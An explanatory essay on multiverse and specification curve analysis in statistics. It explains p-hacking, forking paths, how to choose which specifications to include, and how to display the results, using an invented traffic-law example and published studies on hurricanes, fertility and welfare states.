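# Specification curve and multiverse analysis: checking whether a reported result was cherry-picked

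## Why a true number can still be a selected one

Multiverse analysis checks how far a statistical result depends on the analyst's choices. A published study normally reports one or a few analyses of its data. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs and reports every reasonable one. The results are usually shown as a specification curve, which plots all the estimates in order of size above a panel that marks the choices behind each. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) introduced the plot to address a problem economists had described since at least the 1980s. Researchers can analyse the same data in many defensible ways, and they usually have a stake in which result is published.

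Suppose a city correctly reports that road accidents fell by 20% after a new traffic law, from 60 to 48 per 100,000 drivers. The city still had to choose a baseline year, a follow-up period, and which drivers to count (everyone with a licence, say, or only the young drivers the law targeted). Accident rates vary from year to year, and councils tend to pass traffic laws in bad years. If the baseline is an unusually bad year, the rate will probably fall afterwards whatever the law does.

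Each of these decisions is a fork, an analytic choice with two or more defensible options. A specification is a set of choices, one at every fork, that yields one estimate. Three forks with a few options each give the city twelve specifications, and it announced the estimate from one of them.

The announcement also leaves the estimand vague. An estimand is the exact quantity an analyst sets out to estimate, such as the change in the accident rate that the law caused among all drivers in its first two years. "Accidents fell 20% after the law" could refer to that quantity or to several others. Some forks change only how the analyst estimates the quantity, while others change the quantity itself. For example, the law's effect on young drivers may differ from its effect on all drivers, so estimates of the two can differ without either being wrong.

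Cherry-picking, or selective reporting, means choosing which analysis to report because of the result it gives. If the city used the last full calendar year as its baseline out of habit, it did not cherry-pick, even if another year would have given a much smaller fall. Cherry-picking also does not require hiding anything. The American Statistical Association's *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* warns that merely highlighting a few persuasive results among those reported may distort the evidence.

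### How choice inflates false findings

In much of science, people want a small p-value. Under the American Statistical Association's definition, a p-value is the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. Etz's *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?* quotes the definition in full. The specified model is usually the null hypothesis, that there is no effect. If the city's comparison had p = 0.03, a difference of that size or larger would turn up 3% of the time if the law did nothing and the rest of the model was right. This does not mean that the law has a 97% chance of working.

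By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. P-hacking is a form of cherry-picking in which researchers try analyses until one is statistically significant and then report that one. In *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016), the American Statistical Association warns that p-values reported this way become "essentially uninterpretable". Wasserstein (2019), in an editorial in *The American Statistician*, called for an end to the phrase "statistically significant". Dropping the phrase would not remove the incentive to select, since researchers could still pick the largest or most flattering estimate.

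The arithmetic of p-hacking is simple in the ideal case. Suppose the law did nothing, so the null hypothesis is true. One test at the 5% level then has a 5% chance of a significant result, which would be a false positive. A second, independent test has the same chance. Each stays non-significant with probability 0.95, both do with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the chance that at least one comes out significant is therefore 9.75%. For k independent tests the chance is

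1 − 0.95^k

which is 23% for k = 5, 51% for k = 14 and 64% for k = 20. An analyst with fourteen independent tries at a non-existent effect will more likely than not have something to report.

Real specifications are not independent, though. If the city's analyst swaps one baseline year for another, her follow-up figures stay the same. If she lengthens the follow-up from one year to two, half of the data in the longer period are data she already had. Her estimates therefore tend to move together, and a second one adds less chance of a fluke result than the formula assumes. At the extreme, two specifications are practically the same analysis, as in Simonsohn and colleagues' example of transforming a variable with log(x+1) or log(x+1.1). The formula therefore illustrates only the direction of the problem. The true rate depends on how strongly the estimates correlate, which varies between data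 sets.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments with no real effect. They drew random numbers from a normal distribution and assigned them to two groups of 20, so any significant difference between the groups was a false positive. They then gave an imaginary researcher four freedoms that psychologists commonly used, generated 15,000 samples for each scenario, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses reached p < 0.05.

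| What the researcher may vary | Analyses tried | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measure (two, correlated at 0.50) | A test on each and one on their average | 9.5% |
| Sample size | A test at 20 per group and, if it fails, another after adding 10 per group | 7.7% |
| Gender | No control, control for gender, gender-by-treatment interaction | 11.7% |
| Conditions (three) | Each pair, and a linear trend across all three | 12.6% |
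| Outcome measure and sample size | Both of the above | 14.4% |
| Outcome measure, sample size and gender | All three of the above | 30.9% |
| All four | All of the above | 60.7% |

Correlation between analyses lowers the chance of a false positive. Three independent tests would produce at least one 14.3% of the time, whereas three tests on two correlated measures did so 9.5% of the time. Together, the four freedoms allow up to 72 analyses (3 × 2 × 3 × 4). If these were independent, they would produce a false positive more than 97% of the time. The actual rate was 60.7%, about what eighteen independent tests would produce, but still twelve times the nominal 5%. Even at the stricter threshold of p < 0.01, 21.5% of the samples had a significant result when all four freedoms were used.

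Many researchers check their results as the data come in and stop when they reach significance. In a further simulation, a researcher who started with 10 observations per group, tested again after each additional observation per group, and gave up at 50 found a non-existent effect 22% of the time. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop based on interim results.

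What the 61% implies about the published literature is open to dispute. *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a post on the Replication Index blog, objects that a researcher who combines all four practices in every study is p-hacking massively, which the blogger would call fraud. Using one freedom at a time gives false-positive rates of 8 to 13%, which is bad for a procedure with a nominal 5% but far below 50%. If that little flexibility produced false findings most of the time, it would be reasonable to suppose that many published findings are false. The 61% also assumes that there is no effect and that the researcher uses every available freedom. The share of published results that are false depends on how often both conditions hold, which the simulations don't measure.

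The same article includes a real experiment in which every reported number was true. Twenty University of Pennsylvania undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, and gave their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (20.1 against 21.5 years, p = 0.040). The implied effect is impossible, because a song cannot change anyone's date of birth. This short version met the reporting standards of the day, but Simmons and colleagues then printed a fuller one. They had recruited 34 students and left out a third group, who had heard a children's song. They had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants. They had also asked about a dozen other things, from political orientation to the square root of 100, and used only father's age as a control. Without that control,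 the difference shrank and p rose to 0.33.

Simmons and colleagues considered correcting for the number of tests, for example by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, k, but rejected the idea because nobody can say how many of the available choices contributed to a given finding. Without an agreed rule for counting them, the correction itself becomes another choice left to the researcher.

### Selection without intent

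Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that this problem can arise even when nobody tries analyses until one works. An analyst can run exactly one test, in good faith, on a hypothesis she held beforehand, and still get a p-value that is too small.

A p-value compares the observed result with the results that other data sets would have given if there were no effect. How often those data sets would have produced a significant result depends on what the analyst would have done with each of them. The 5% false-positive rate holds if she would have run the same test every time, but not if she would have looked at the numbers and chosen a sensible comparison based on them.

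Gelman and Loken put this in symbols. Let y be the data, T the test and φ the choices that go into it. An analyst who makes those choices beforehand computes T(y; φ). One who fishes computes T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think analysts commonly compute T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose choices depend on the data.

The invented city shows how close this is to fishing. Suppose again that the law did nothing, and that the analyst has figures for two separate groups of drivers, equally large and equally variable. She plots both, sees a larger change among the young, and tests only that group, which seems sensible to her because the law was about young drivers. Had the other group changed more, she would have tested that one instead. Her one test is therefore significant exactly when at least one of the two possible tests would have been. Her false-positive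 rate is 9.75%, the same as if she had run both tests and reported only the stronger result. She doesn't notice that she made a choice, because with these data only one test looks sensible.

Gelman and Loken's published cases include a 2013 study by the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy replied to critics that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this, but a pattern in red alone, in pink alone, or only among the students in the sample would also have fitted the hypothesis. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. Another team, writing in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, and each team found a statistically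 significant result with its own rule.

Gelman and Loken admit that it seems unfair to criticise people for analyses they never ran, but reply that anyone who relies on p-values has already accepted reasoning about data that never occurred. The reply is sound, but nobody can observe what a researcher would have done with other data, so the argument undermines a p-value without supplying a corrected one. The two fertility studies are evidence that the teams had choices, but they cannot show what either team would have chosen with different data. Gelman and Loken also acknowledge that multiplicity does most damage when effects are small and measurements noisy, and little when both the sample and the effect are large.

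The argument does change what counts as adequate disclosure. Under the 2016 statement on p-values, researchers should disclose how many analyses they ran and which ones. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but added that this is not enough, because a researcher who truthfully reports a single analysis may still have chosen it based on the data.

### What fixing the analysis in advance does

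The most direct remedy is preregistration, in which researchers write down their measures and analyses, with a time stamp, before they collect any data. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) call it the only way to demonstrate irrefutably that a key analysis was not p-hacked. It also deals with forking paths, since choices made before the data exist cannot depend on them. It is less useful for data that already exist, such as accident records or election returns, and for these Simmons and colleagues recommend showing that the result survives many equally valid specifications. If the city had filed its plan before the law took effect, nobody could say that it picked the baseline to get the 20%, but the 20% might still depend on that baseline. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that when valid analyses disagree, planning to run only one commits the researcher blindly to one of the conclusions.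 They propose running, and where possible preregistering, every specification that fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not merely duplicate another, so that readers can see which choices the conclusion depends on.

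## Deciding which alternative analyses count

A multiverse analysis can mislead in the same way as a single estimate, because someone has to choose which specifications to include. The city's analyst could make the 20% fall in accidents look solid by leaving out every baseline that shrinks it, and a critic could make it look like a fluke by adding a hundred baselines that make no sense.

Simonsohn and colleagues set three conditions for a reasonable specification (theory, validity and no duplicates), and each rules out some analyses the city could run. Using parking fines as the outcome would fail on theory, because fines don't show whether the law prevents accidents. Comparing the winter before the law with the summer after it would be invalid, because accident rates change with the seasons. Calculating the percentage fall in accidents per 1,000 drivers as well as per 100,000 would be redundant,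 because the two percentages are always equal.

Simonsohn and colleagues picture the possible specifications as nested sets. The outermost set holds every specification anyone could run, possibly an infinite number. Inside it are the specifications a given researcher considers valid, and inside those, the ones left after she drops duplicates. The smallest set is the handful whose results she would normally publish. In a multiverse analysis, she reports all the valid specifications that aren't duplicates, but she doesn't have to run analyses she believes are wrong.

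Competent researchers will differ over which analyses they consider reasonable, and their results can conflict for two reasons. They may agree almost entirely about which analyses are valid but each report a different handful. If both reported everything they considered reasonable, their results would largely coincide. Or they may agree on very few analyses, because they start from different theories or distrust each other's statistical methods. Simonsohn and colleagues think that more analysis won't settle this second kind of disagreement, and that it calls for better theory or training.

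### From forks to a list

To build the set of analyses, a researcher lists every decision between the raw data and the estimate, lists the defensible options for each, forms every combination of those options, and deletes the combinations that are invalid, inconsistent or redundant. In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) suggest judging whether an analysis is defensible by asking if the researcher could justify it to peer reviewers as the only analysis in the paper. They apply this test to whole combinations as well as to single options. A strict rule for removing outliers (extreme observations) and a complex statistical model may each be defensible alone, but using both on a small sample can produce unstable results.

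One of the fertility studies that Gelman and Loken discussed makes a good worked example. In 2013 Durante, Rae and Griskevicius reported that the link between fertility and religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships. The researchers who coined the name "multiverse analysis" in 2016 went back to the data and found five forks in how Durante and her colleagues had prepared them:

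- Which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, and which days to compare them with (five options).
- How to estimate when a woman's next period will start (two options). The analyst can use the cycle length computed from the dates of her last two periods, or the typical length she reports.
- How to classify women who answered "dating or involved with only one partner" (three options). They can count as single, count as being in a relationship, or drop out of the analysis.
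- Whether to exclude women with irregular cycles (three options). The analyst can exclude nobody, exclude on the computed cycle length, or exclude on the reported one.
- Whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two options).

This makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, some of them inconsistent. An analyst might predict a woman's next period from the cycle length she reported, then use the computed length to decide whether her cycle is irregular, or do the reverse. Either way, the analysis relies on two different lengths for the same woman. Each mismatch occurs in 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations, so 60 drop out and 120 remain. In a second study, Durante and her colleagues also asked women when they expected their next period, which adds a third option to the second fork. That makes 270 combinations, or 210 after the same 60 drop out.

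Statistical models add further choices. In 2014 Jung and colleagues reported that hurricanes with more feminine names had killed more people, and proposed that people find such storms less threatening and prepare less. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson identified five major decisions behind this result and counted 1,728 reasonable specifications. They list the options in a supplement to *Specification curve analysis*, the 2020 journal version of their paper.

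| Decision | Options, with the original study's choice first | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Which storms to include | Drop the two deadliest (Katrina and Audrey); drop only Katrina; drop none; drop the two deadliest and also the one, two or three most damaging of the rest | 6 |
| How to measure femininity | Raters' scores from 1 to 11; male or female | 2 |
| Which regression model | Negative binomial (designed for counts); ordinary least squares on the logarithm of deaths plus one | 2 |
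| What the theory predicts | Femininity matters more in more destructive storms (five versions, which measure a storm's force differently); femininity raises deaths in general. Each with damage in dollars or in logarithms | 12 |
| What to control for | Nothing; year combined with damage; before or after 1979 combined with damage | 3 |

These options multiply to 864, half the stated total, and the supplement's section on hurricanes doesn't explain the difference. Simonsohn and colleagues may have combined every option for dropping the deadliest storms (none, one or two) with every option for dropping the most damaging ones (none, one, two or three). That would give twelve outlier rules instead of six, and 1,728 specifications, but a reader cannot rebuild the set from the list alone.

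The set also leaves out options that Simonsohn and colleagues call sensible. Jung and colleagues used a government list of Atlantic hurricanes, but tropical storms and hurricanes elsewhere also have gendered names and kill people. Simonsohn and colleagues kept to the original list because few papers can extend their data so easily.

The journal that published the hurricane study also published four critiques of it, which disagreed about which analyses were valid. Two objected to including storms with more than 100 deaths. A third wanted the model to include an interaction between a storm's intensity and the damage it did, and the fourth wanted damage removed from the model. Simonsohn and colleagues avoided taking sides, because the original result lost its statistical significance under almost any other choice, including choices unrelated to these disputes.

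### Time windows, subgroups and baselines

Anyone who reports a trend has to choose a first and a last year, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Suppose there are T years of data and the analyst rejects any window shorter than L years. There is one window of T years, two windows of T − 1 years, and so on down to T − L + 1 windows of exactly L years. Adding these up gives

(T − L + 1)(T − L + 2) / 2

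windows. With 20 years of accident records and a minimum of 10 years, that is 11 × 12 / 2 = 66.

Suppose the city's analyst also considers three groups (all drivers, drivers under 25, and drivers 25 and over) and four baselines. The analyst could compare the accident rate after the law with the rate in the last year before it, the average of the last two years before it, the average of all the earlier years in the window, or a straight-line trend fitted to those earlier years and carried forward. Combining every option gives 66 × 3 × 4 = 792 specifications.

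Most of these don't meet the three conditions. If the law took effect at the start of year 11, six of the 66 windows contain fewer than two years before or after it, and the analyst can reasonably reject them as too lopsided. That leaves 60 windows and 720 specifications, many of them duplicates. If the baseline is the last year before the law, the first year of the window makes no difference, so the 60 windows give only nine different estimates, one for each possible final year. The two-year average also gives only nine. In the three windows with exactly two years before the law, the average of all the earlier years is the same as the two-year average. Without the duplicates, there are 9 + 9 + 57 + 60 = 135 specifications for each group of drivers, or 405 in all.

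Even these 405 answer several different questions. If the estimand is the law's effect on all drivers in its first two years, estimates for young drivers belong in a separate analysis. So do estimates for the first ten years, because the effect may fade once the police lose interest. With the group fixed at all drivers and the final year at year 12, the ten-year minimum leaves three windows, starting in years 1, 2 and 3, which contain ten, nine and eight years before the law. Eight specifications remain, each with a different pre-law baseline: the last year, the last two years, the averages of the last eight, nine and ten years, and the trends fitted to those three periods.

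An option changes the question if the answer could differ even with perfect data. For example, perfect data could give one answer for young drivers and another for all drivers. Changing the baseline keeps the question the same, because every baseline estimates the accident rate that the city would have had in years 11 and 12 without the law. Estimates that answer other questions can still be worth reporting, but on separate curves. If the analyst pooled all 405 estimates, a real difference between age groups would look like instability.

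Small changes to the sample are harder to classify. Dropping two hurricanes slightly changes the set of storms that the estimate describes. In *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, Prallon (2026) treats the reruns that researchers add to support a main result as regressions that may be biased. She proposes a "robustness radius", which measures how far the estimands of the reruns differ from that of the main specification. The radius treats the difference as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question, but the researcher still has to choose the main specification and the reruns.

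### Decisions that are not arbitrary

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, objected that researchers were calling options arbitrary with little guidance on how to tell whether they were. They sort decisions into three types. In a Type E decision, the researcher has good reason in advance to consider the options equivalent, meaning that they measure the same thing, target the same effect and do so with similar precision. These options belong in the same multiverse analysis. In a Type N decision, the options are not equivalent, and the researcher should use only the better one. In a Type U decision, the researcher cannot tell whether the options are equivalent.

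Options can be common in the literature without being equivalent. Short and colleagues give the example of a test in which people detect a signal. Some researchers score the share of correct answers, while others use d′, which corrects for a person's tendency to answer "yes". Either would pass peer review, but the first measures overall accuracy and the second measures sensitivity, so a researcher interested in sensitivity shouldn't treat them as interchangeable.

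Control variables cause the most trouble. A control variable is one that the analyst holds constant to compare like with like. If petrol became more expensive in the year of the new traffic law and people drove less, the analyst should control for the price of petrol, or she will credit the law with a fall in accidents that the price caused. But she should not control for driving speed if the law prevents accidents only by making people drive more slowly. Holding speed constant means comparing drivers who go equally fast before and after the law, so she would find no difference and conclude that the law did nothing, even if it caused the whole 20% fall.

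Controlling for a variable can also make an effect appear where none exists. For example, a safety course might have no effect, so that one driver in ten has an accident each year with or without it. An insurer gives a discount to everyone who took the course and to everyone who had no accident. Among drivers with the discount, one in ten of those who took the course had an accident. None of the others did, because they got the discount for being accident-free. An analyst who controls for the discount would wrongly conclude that the course causes accidents. Statisticians call the discount a collider, a variable that both the supposed cause and the outcome affect.

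Whether to control for speed or the discount is therefore a Type N decision. Running the analysis both ways would add wrong estimates to the curve, and a reader could mistake their spread for real uncertainty about the law or the course. Simonsohn and colleagues had already noticed that controls differ from choices such as outlier rules, because an effect estimated with a control often means something quite different from one estimated without it.

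Sometimes the analyst doesn't know which way the causation runs. Drivers may have slowed down because of the law, or because the police started a speed campaign in the same month. Speed is a bad control in the first case and a necessary one in the second, so the decision is Type U. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend that multiverse analyses be openly exploratory in such cases.

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, find these distinctions sensible in theory but difficult in practice. They expect Type U decisions to be common, because social scientists are often unsure of the causal model. A researcher who wants to explore different sets of covariates is then supposed to run a separate multiverse analysis for each set, which means more work for her and her readers. They also worry that, without preregistration, researchers may call options equivalent when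 the results suit them.

### The dispute over 396 million regressions

Early multiverse analyses were small. The researchers who ran 120 and 210 specifications on the fertility data expected a typical multiverse analysis to be even smaller. In 2025 the journal PNAS published one with billions of estimates, and then a debate about whether most of those estimates belonged in the analysis.

Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, examined four topics: the generosity of welfare states, democratisation, regional public goods in China, and trust in institutions. For the welfare state they collected data on 33 countries and picked 18 factors that earlier studies had linked to generosity. Every possible selection of one or more of the 18 makes 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 sets of controls. They combined each set with

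- seven groups of countries,
- three periods (1980–2000, 2000–2016 and the two together),
- six measures of generosity,
- four versions of the model that do or don't give each country and each year its own starting level, and
- three ways of calculating the margin of error.

The last five forks make 1,512 combinations, and 262,143 × 1,512 comes to 396,360,216 regressions.

The great majority of the 18 factors were statistically significant in only 20% to 40% of the estimates, even at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. Almost all had both positive and negative estimates. To find which choices were responsible, Ganslmeier and Vlandas picked a specification at random, changed one choice and checked whether the result switched between significantly positive, significantly negative and not significant. They did this 50,000 times for each factor. Changing the countries or the years altered the result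 far more often than changing the controls, and further tests suggested that the choice of outcome measure also mattered. Results for trust in institutions, which came from large surveys, were more stable. Ganslmeier and Vlandas don't claim that their four topics are representative.

They expected the objection that many of the models might be bad. In one check they dropped every regression in which the factor of interest was closely correlated with a control, and in another they kept only the 10% of models that fitted the data best. The shares of significant results hardly changed.

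Katrin Auspurg, a sociologist in Munich, reanalysed their work and replied in a letter to the journal. According to Rohrer and colleagues, she found that many of the models were no longer justified once she had chosen a clear estimand, and that these models produced much of the variation. On this account, Ganslmeier and Vlandas had combined uncertainty about which question to ask with uncertainty about its answer. *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), an announcement from her research group, Quantitative Social Research, also criticises selecting models by how well they fit. The insurer's discount shows why fit is a poor guide. Everyone without the discount had an accident, so a model that includes it will predict accidents very well and still get the effect of the course wrong.

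Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, answered that researchers disagree about which analyses are justified. They accept that colliders and variables affected by the supposed cause can be problematic controls, but point out that leaving variables out also risks bias. The type of model that Auspurg prefers, which gives each country its own starting level, can amplify bias too. Scholars also disagree about whether to test a theory of the welfare state on all rich countries, the European Union or only Western Europe, and about which index of democracy to use. Narrowing the set of analyses first, they argue, risks assuming away the disagreements that the method is meant to explore.

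Ganslmeier and Vlandas also cited her own results against her. Even within her restricted set of models, more than 65% of the estimates of the link between union membership and social spending were not statistically significant, which they take as proof that the link isn't robust. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because with at most 33 countries, an estimate can miss significance for lack of data even if every specification gives about the same positive number. To establish instability, they would need to show that the estimates in her set differ in size or direction, and their reply contains no figures on that.

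Auspurg's objection also affects their main finding. If strong unions raised social spending before 2000 but not afterwards, changing the period should change the estimate. The same is true of groups of countries. Some of the sensitivity to samples may therefore reflect real differences between times and places, and counting how often results change cannot show how much.

Ganslmeier and Vlandas are right that nobody can narrow the set without making contestable judgements, but the 396 million regressions don't all answer the same question. Rohrer and colleagues suggest that the right set depends on what the analysis is for. Someone who wants to know the effect of unions on social spending should include only models that estimate that effect. A study of how much freedom researchers have had to reach the result they like can include several estimands, as long as researchers might plausibly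 have tried them. The 396 million regressions are better evidence about that freedom than about the effect of unions.

### Who draws up the list

The simplest arrangement is for the researcher who did the study to list the alternative analyses. She knows the data, but she won't think of everything, and she may have a result she wants to protect. Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may look back at their own specification curve and realise they could also have tried another model or time window. But they argue that it is harder to select a whole family of analyses unnoticed than a single one, and that even an incomplete set of 1,728 specifications is far larger than the one to twenty in a typical paper. In *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis*, Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues agree that multiverse analyses are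 probably less open to bias than single analyses, but warn that a researcher can still add or omit options selectively.

Taking the options from published work slightly limits the analyst's freedom to choose them. In the fertility example, the alternative definitions of fertile days came from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, so it would be hard for them to call those definitions unreasonable. Rohrer and colleagues think this is a good way to find out what a particular team might have done, but less suited to finding out whether fertility affects religiosity, since a field can repeat a poor method for years. They would rather measure fertility on a continuous scale than split women into two groups, but the list of 120 doesn't include that option. Short and colleagues add that a literature review inherits publication bias, because analyses that produced nothing publishable are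 missing from it. The reviewer also has to choose the search criteria.

Heyman and colleagues propose crowdsourcing the list, so that no single author controls it. They tried this on a project about semantic priming, the tendency to recognise a word faster after seeing a related one, and report that it made the analysis more objective and transparent. Short and colleagues describe a version in which independent experts, or teams of them, each submit the one analysis they prefer. Crowds overlook things too, and their members may not all be answering the same question. Differing questions have already been a problem in many-analysts studies, in which independent researchers analyse the same data. Rohrer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of one such study by Auspurg and her colleague Josef Brüderl, who found that the results varied much less when they kept only the analyses that plausibly targeted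 the same estimand. A crowd therefore needs to know the estimand before it suggests options.

Short and colleagues recommend preregistering the list with the reasons for it, and recording every combination the researcher deleted and why. They also describe data-based ways to prune the set, for example by keeping only specifications that are similar enough on a chosen criterion. This can work if the criterion is something like measurement reliability, but if it is the estimate itself, the researcher will be deleting the specifications that disagree with the rest.

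## Running every analysis and reading the results

The city's claim about road accidents has only three forks, so its analyst can run every specification by hand. Suppose the law took effect in January 2022 and she has seven years of accident rates per 100,000 drivers:

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 50 | 48 | 52 | 49 | 60 | 48 | 51 |
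| Young drivers | 80 | 84 | 82 | 78 | 96 | 84 | 86 |

As her baseline she can take the year before the law (2021), the mean of the last three years before it (2019–21) or the mean of all five (2017–21). For the follow-up she can use 2022 alone or the mean of 2022 and 2023, and she can count all drivers or only the young ones. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications, each of which gives a percentage change:

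100 × (rate after − rate before) / rate before

The mean rate for all drivers fell 7.8%, from (52 + 49 + 60) / 3 = 53.7 in 2019–21 to 49.5 in 2022–23. The table lists all twelve results in order of size.

| | Drivers | Baseline | Follow-up | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 2021 | 2022 | 60.0 | 48.0 | −20.0% |
| 2 | All | 2021 | 2022–23 | 60.0 | 49.5 | −17.5% |
| 3 | Young | 2021 | 2022 | 96.0 | 84.0 | −12.5% |
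| 4 | Young | 2021 | 2022–23 | 96.0 | 85.0 | −11.5% |
| 5 | All | 2019–21 | 2022 | 53.7 | 48.0 | −10.6% |
| 6 | All | 2019–21 | 2022–23 | 53.7 | 49.5 | −7.8% |
| 7 | All | 2017–21 | 2022 | 51.8 | 48.0 | −7.3% |
| 8 | All | 2017–21 | 2022–23 | 51.8 | 49.5 | −4.4% |
| 9 | Young | 2019–21 | 2022 | 85.3 | 84.0 | −1.6% |
| 10 | Young | 2019–21 | 2022–23 | 85.3 | 85.0 | −0.4% |
| 11 | Young | 2017–21 | 2022 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 0.0% |
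| 12 | Young | 2017–21 | 2022–23 | 84.0 | 85.0 | +1.2% |

The city announced the largest fall of the twelve. The median change is −7.55%, well under half of that.

The choice of baseline matters most. The mean change is −15.4% with the 2021 baseline, −5.1% with the three-year mean and −2.6% with the five-year mean, a range of almost 13 points. Switching from all drivers to young drivers moves the mean by about 7 points (from −11.3% to −4.1%), and adding a second year of follow-up moves it by only 2 (from −8.7% to −6.7%). The baseline matters this much because accident rates were unusually high in 2021. The rate for all drivers was 60, after four years between 48 and 52, and the rate for young drivers also jumped. Against either of the longer baselines, the accident rate of young drivers hardly changed, which weakens the city's case because the law targeted them.

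The twelve results cover four different estimands, because the analyst varied both the group and the period. Together they show what the city could have announced. Only three of them estimate the law's effect on all drivers in its first two years, with falls of 17.5%, 7.8% and 4.4%. These three differ only in the baseline, but the largest fall is about four times the smallest.

### Drawing and reading the curve

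A specification curve turns the table on its side. Each estimate becomes a dot in the upper panel, and each option gets a row in the lower one, with a mark under every specification that uses it. For the accident figures the lower panel looks like this, with the changes from the upper panel written along the top:

| | −20.0 | −17.5 | −12.5 | −11.5 | −10.6 | −7.8 | −7.3 | −4.4 | −1.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
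|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** 2021 | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | | | | | |
| 2019–21 | | | | | ● | ● | | | ● | ● | | |
| 2017–21 | | | | | | | ● | ● | | | ● | ● |
| **Follow-up** 2022 | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | |
| 2022–23 | | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● |
| **Drivers** all | ● | ● | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| young | | | ● | ● | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |

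An option's marks spread evenly along the row if it makes little difference, and bunch at one end if it strongly affects the result. Here the marks for the two follow-ups alternate all the way across, while all four marks for the 2021 baseline are on the left. Combinations of options can matter too. The four results on the right all come from young drivers and a baseline of several years.

In an online statistics course, Nettle applies the method to a 2017 study by Atkinson, Smulders and Wallenberg. They reported a link between being a tomboy and the relative length of the index and ring fingers, which may reflect testosterone before birth. They could have used the right hand, the left hand or the average of the two, taken logarithms or not, and controlled for age, ethnicity, both or neither, which makes 24 specifications. The eight that use the right hand all show a significant negative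 association, and the other sixteen don't. Logarithms and controls make almost no difference, so the finding depends on the choice of hand. Atkinson and her co-authors had said that they found the link only in the right hand, and they cited earlier studies that favoured using it. But they hadn't preregistered the choice, and Nettle concludes that readers can't tell whether they expected the right-hand result in advance.

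Most published curves also show how uncertain each estimate is, with a confidence interval around the dot or a different colour for significant results. The accident table doesn't, and its twelve changes would be the same whether the city had 100,000 drivers or a million. With 100,000 drivers, the actual numbers of accidents would be 60 and 48. If the underlying risk stayed the same and accidents happened independently, two years would differ by 12 or more about a quarter of the time. With a million drivers, the numbers would be 600 and 480, and chance would almost never produce that gap.

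For their 1,728 hurricane specifications, Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the others. The 100 most extreme estimates therefore take up a third of the plot's width but make up less than 6% of the set, so a reader can't reliably judge proportions by eye. Across the full set, the estimates range from about one fewer death to twelve more for a storm with a feminine name. Only twenty are negative, and these come from unusual combinations of choices, such as leaving out the year and using ordinary least squares. But only 37 (2%) of all the estimates are statistically significant.

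### Histograms and grids of p-values

*A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports* (Hall, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examined the plots in 43 articles and rated how well each type helps readers with tasks such as finding the range of results or tracing a result back to the choices behind it. A histogram is best at showing where results cluster. A histogram of the accident figures would have two estimates at −15% or below, three between −15% and −10%, two between −10% and −5%, and five above −5%. A specification curve shows clusters only as flat stretches, which are harder to see. But the histogram doesn't show that the 2021 baseline produced the four largest falls.

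The researchers who reanalysed the fertility studies displayed their p-values in a grid, with one cell for each specification and the significant cells shaded. The rows and columns branch like a family tree, with one fork at each level, which makes some combinations easy to spot. For religiosity, one way of classifying women's relationships gave mostly non-significant results. Under the other two, significance depended largely on which days counted as fertile. Hall and colleagues point out that such patterns are easy to see only if the forks are in a helpful order, and that a grid becomes unwieldy when there are many forks. A grid of p-values also doesn't show the size of the effect, and a shift from p = 0.049 to p = 0.051 changes a cell's shading.

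The specification curve supports more of these tasks than a histogram does, but it shows combinations of options poorly, because specifications that share two options may be far apart on the plot. Some researchers therefore sort the specifications by fork first and by effect size second. For very large sets, medical researchers have used a scatter plot with the effect on one axis and the p-value on the other. One such analysis varied 13 optional controls, which gave 2¹³ = 8,192 specifications. A scatter plot can hold any number of points, but it can show the influence of only one or two forks at a time.

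### When the set is too large to run

Running every specification is difficult when each one takes a long time, as it can with brain recordings, or when there are hundreds of millions. Splitting the work between many processors may be enough. If it isn't, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend running a random sample of, say, a few thousand specifications.

A random sample describes the bulk of the results well. Suppose a share p of all the specifications gives a positive estimate. In a sample of n specifications, the share will typically be off by about

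√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is 1.1 percentage points for p = 0.5 and n = 2,000. The error is nearly the same whether the full set has 100,000 specifications or 396 million.

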